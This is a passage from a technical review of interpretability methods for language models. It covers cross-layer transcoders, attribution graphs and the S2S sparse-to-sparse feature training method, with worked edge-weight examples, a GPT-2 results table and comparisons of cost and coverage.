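Here d_i^l combines all the decoder vectors of feature i at layer l, and λ and c are chosen constants. The tanh function levels off as its input grows, so the penalty hardly rises when an already strong feature becomes stronger. If several MLPs in a row strengthen the same concept, one CLT feature can represent all their contributions, which shortens the path a researcher has to follow.

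The largest cross-layer transcoder (CLT) for an 18-layer test model had 10 million features. When the team used it in place of every MLP, the most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of the test prompts. The test excluded the easiest predictions by including only cases where the original model was right but less than 80% confident. CLTs did better than separate transcoders for each layer. A replacement model that gives a different top token half the time is a poor guide to how the original works, so the team corrects it before analysing a prompt.

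### Attribution graphs

For each prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add back the part of every MLP output that the CLT failed to reconstruct. They also freeze two things at their values from the original run: the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier tokens, and the denominators used to normalise the state. The corrected model reproduces the original activations and output exactly, and each feature's pre-activation becomes a sum of contributions from earlier nodes. An edge is one of these contributions. For a source feature s and a target feature t, it is

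A(s→t) = a_s Σ_l d_s^l · J_l e_t

where a_s is the source's activation, d_s^l is the vector it contributes to the MLP output at layer l, and e_t is the target's encoder direction. The sum runs from the source's layer to the last layer before the target's. J_l accounts for the route between them through residual connections and frozen attention.

Suppose a layer-3 feature has an activation of 4 and contributes along (0.5, 0) at layer 3 and (0.2, 0.1) at layer 4. A layer-5 feature on the same token has the encoder direction (0.6, 0.8). Ignoring attention and normalisation, the dot products of the two contribution vectors with the encoder direction are 0.30 and 0.20. They sum to 0.50, so the edge weight is 4 × 0.50 = 2.0.

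If the layer-5 feature is on a later token, attention has to carry the contribution. If one attention head in layer 5 gives the source token a weight of 0.25 and copies the direction unchanged, the edge is 0.5. A similarity graph would miss this link if the two features never fire on the same token, as in the earlier example of "New" and "York".

The nodes are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the possible next tokens and the reconstruction errors. An error node has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so the graph can show that the missing information matters but not how the model produced it. Unlike the edges in sparse feature circuits, these edges don't depend on a task metric. Researchers use the output only to decide which nodes to keep.

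Researchers have to discard most of the nodes and edges in a feature graph. About a hundred features are active on each token, and the graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. The default pruning settings remove about 90% of the nodes and reduce the behaviour explained by about 20%. This often leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so researchers also group similar features by hand.

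For example, the model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the simplified graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" lead to groups of features that promote each word's first letter in the right position, and these groups support the answer "DAG". The groups make the graph readable, but another researcher might divide the same features differently.

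Grouping features automatically would make the choice of groups repeatable. Community detection could do this, but standard modularity ignores the direction and sign of edges, and both matter in an attribution graph. Cao, Do and Thai propose using their optimal transport distance to compress circuits as well as to match features between layers. Deng and colleagues also find modules automatically, from single prompts, but they use correlations instead of computed contributions.

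### How faithful the graphs are

Adding the errors back makes the corrected model match the original run exactly, so the match isn't evidence that the two models work in the same way. Even a CLT with no active features would match if the error nodes supplied all the missing information. To test whether the mechanisms are the same, Ameisen and colleagues push the original model's state in a feature's direction and compare the changes in other features and in the output with the graph's predictions. The results generally agreed with the graphs, with some deviations. These tests are more demanding than steering experiments that measure only the final text.

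Other researchers can run similar tests with Hanna and colleagues' *circuit-tracer*, which lets them set a transcoder feature to any value and observe the output. Anthropic released the software with examples from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Neuronpedia hosts replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind. Wider use makes errors easier to find, but reproducing a graph with the same type of transcoder doesn't test whether the transcoder matches the model's own mechanism.

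Ameisen and colleagues also tried to find links that hold across prompts by studying the CLT's weights directly. Interference often made these links harder to interpret, because two features can have a large weight between them even if they rarely or never fire together. The approach did help explain how the model adds small numbers. Weighting each connection by how often its two features fire together would reduce the interference, and an activation-based feature graph measures this joint activity.

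### Training each layer to predict the next

Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, keep a separate dictionary for each layer but train the dictionaries to correspond. Their method, S2S, has two phases:

1. Each layer's encoder selects 64 features, and its decoder uses them to predict the state after that layer. The loss is ‖ĥ − h‖², where h is the real next state.
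2. The encoder now selects only 32 features. The next layer's encoder reads the predicted state, and training compares the features it selects, ẑ, with those it selects from the real state, z. The loss is ‖ẑ − z‖².

The last layer's dictionary has no dictionary after it, so in both phases it learns to reproduce the model's output probabilities. The second phase trains the dictionaries in order from the last layer to the first. Each one learns to predict the features of the dictionary after it, which is already trained and stays fixed.

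A link is an entry in the decoder-to-encoder matrix, W_enc^{t+1} W_dec^t. To measure how focused the links are, Kaneko and colleagues take the absolute values of an upstream feature's links to all downstream features and calculate the share that belongs to the five largest. They tested eight models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Gemma and Llama families and reimplemented the other methods for comparison. S2S had the highest share in every model. The results for GPT-2 small were:

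| Method | Share of the five largest links | Predictability of the next layer (R²) | Change in output (KL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAEs | 0.206 | 0.294 | 0.094 |
| Transcoders | 0.268 | 0.333 | 0.081 |
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.315 | 0.370 | 0.073 |
| Crosscoder | 0.345 | 0.394 | 0.066 |
| S2S | 0.495 | 0.543 | 0.056 |

R² measures how well a linear map predicts the next layer's pre-activations. The last column shows how much the model's output probabilities change when the method's reconstruction replaces the state after one layer, so lower is better.

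Kaneko and colleagues warn that their measures of correspondence overlap with the training target. S2S learns to make one layer's features predict the next layer's, so a high score mainly shows that the training worked. For example, a control that mapped one set of features directly to the next reached a share of 0.766, averaged over the eight models, but its R² was only 0.309. Using the old state as the new one gave a higher R², 0.323.

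The shares are also surprisingly high for dictionaries of this size. The study uses 12,288 features per layer for GPT-2 small, and random directions in the model's 768 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.029. If all encoder vectors had equal length, the absolute cosines of the unrelated features would add up to about 350, so five perfect matches would account for only 1.4% of the total. A share of 20% or 50% suggests that some encoder vectors are much longer than others or that the directions are far from random. If the same few long vectors dominated every feature's links, the share would be high without any real correspondence between features.

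A small test of whether linked features share a meaning gives evidence against that explanation. The team paired 50 features from layer 17 of GPT-2 Large with their strongest targets in the next layer. One language model described the features, and another compared the descriptions and judged that 72% of the S2S pairs represented the same concept. It judged the same of 2% of random pairs and 48% of pairs from e2e-SAEs, which are trained to preserve the model's output as well as its internal state.

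Some features also kept a strong successor over several layers. In one chain in GPT-2 Large, the strongest link for a feature for praise such as "excellent performance" held 31%, 29% and 27% of the total at the three steps from layer 14 to layer 17. In another chain, a feature for local syntax gradually lost its successor as the strongest link's share fell from 17% to 7%.

### What the interventions test

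Kaneko and colleagues treat steering and ablation as their main independent evidence. They adjusted every method to change the output probabilities by the same amount, then steered each model towards positive or negative sentiment and towards truthful answers. S2S had the largest effect in 15 of 16 combinations of model and task, and significantly beat every other method in 12. The exception was sentiment in Pythia-160M, where e2e-SAEs scored 0.158 and S2S scored 0.152.

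In GPT-2 small, steering with S2S shifted the probability of positive sentiment by 0.167 on average, compared with 0.124 for ordinary SAEs. It also raised accuracy on a multiple-choice test of truthfulness by 34.7 percentage points. This gain is very large for such a small model and was measured on only 163 questions, so it needs independent replication.

These experiments, like steering along a flow graph, test the features more than the links. The steering experiment adds a vector to the features at every layer, chosen by comparing average activations on positive and negative examples. It never uses the matrix that links one layer to the next. The ablation test removes the most active features at one layer and measures the output, but doesn't check whether their supposed successors switch off.

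Training for correspondence also favours features that help predict the next layer, so S2S may leave out a concept that one layer represents and the next discards. A high rate of persistence could then reflect the training more than the model. S2S is more useful for following surviving features across layers than for counting them, for which separate dictionaries with a baseline for random seeds are more suitable.

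### Cost, coverage and attention

| Method | What counts as a link | Text covered | Is attention explained? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity graph | Similar activations or weights | A large sample, or no text if it uses weights | No |
| Multi-layer SAE | The same feature firing at several layers | Any text | No |
| Crosscoder | One feature with decoder vectors at several layers | Any text | No |
| Attribution graph | Contribution to a later feature's pre-activation | One prompt | Only what attention moves |
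| S2S | Decoder-to-encoder product after joint training | Any text | No |

Similarity graphs take the least computation when someone has already released suitable dictionaries, because they require no further training. Training a multi-layer SAE takes about as much computation as training one SAE per layer on the same number of tokens. Training a crosscoder with F features takes as much as training a full set of SAEs with F features each. For Gemma 2 2B, Kaneko and colleagues needed 8.2 hours on one GPU to train ordinary SAEs, 12.3 for S2S and 34.4 for a CLT. The CLT figure doesn't include the time needed to build a graph for each prompt.

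A CLT is worth the extra computation for explaining how the model produced a particular answer. It is less suitable for finding out what usually happens to a concept, which would require graphs for many prompts and a way to combine them. A similarity graph or a shared dictionary covers much more text but can't separate the contributions to a single activation.

None of these methods fully explains attention. S2S predicts a token's next state from its current one, so it can't predict what attention will bring from other tokens unless the current state already contains some information about it. Attribution graphs follow information from one token to another, but they take the attention pattern as given. In the "DAG" example, "National" has little direct influence on the answer. Ameisen and colleagues suspect it mainly affects where the model attends, which the graph can't show. Liu and Deng's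 method uses weights to predict which features affect attention, so it could help, but it covers only the step from one layer to the next.
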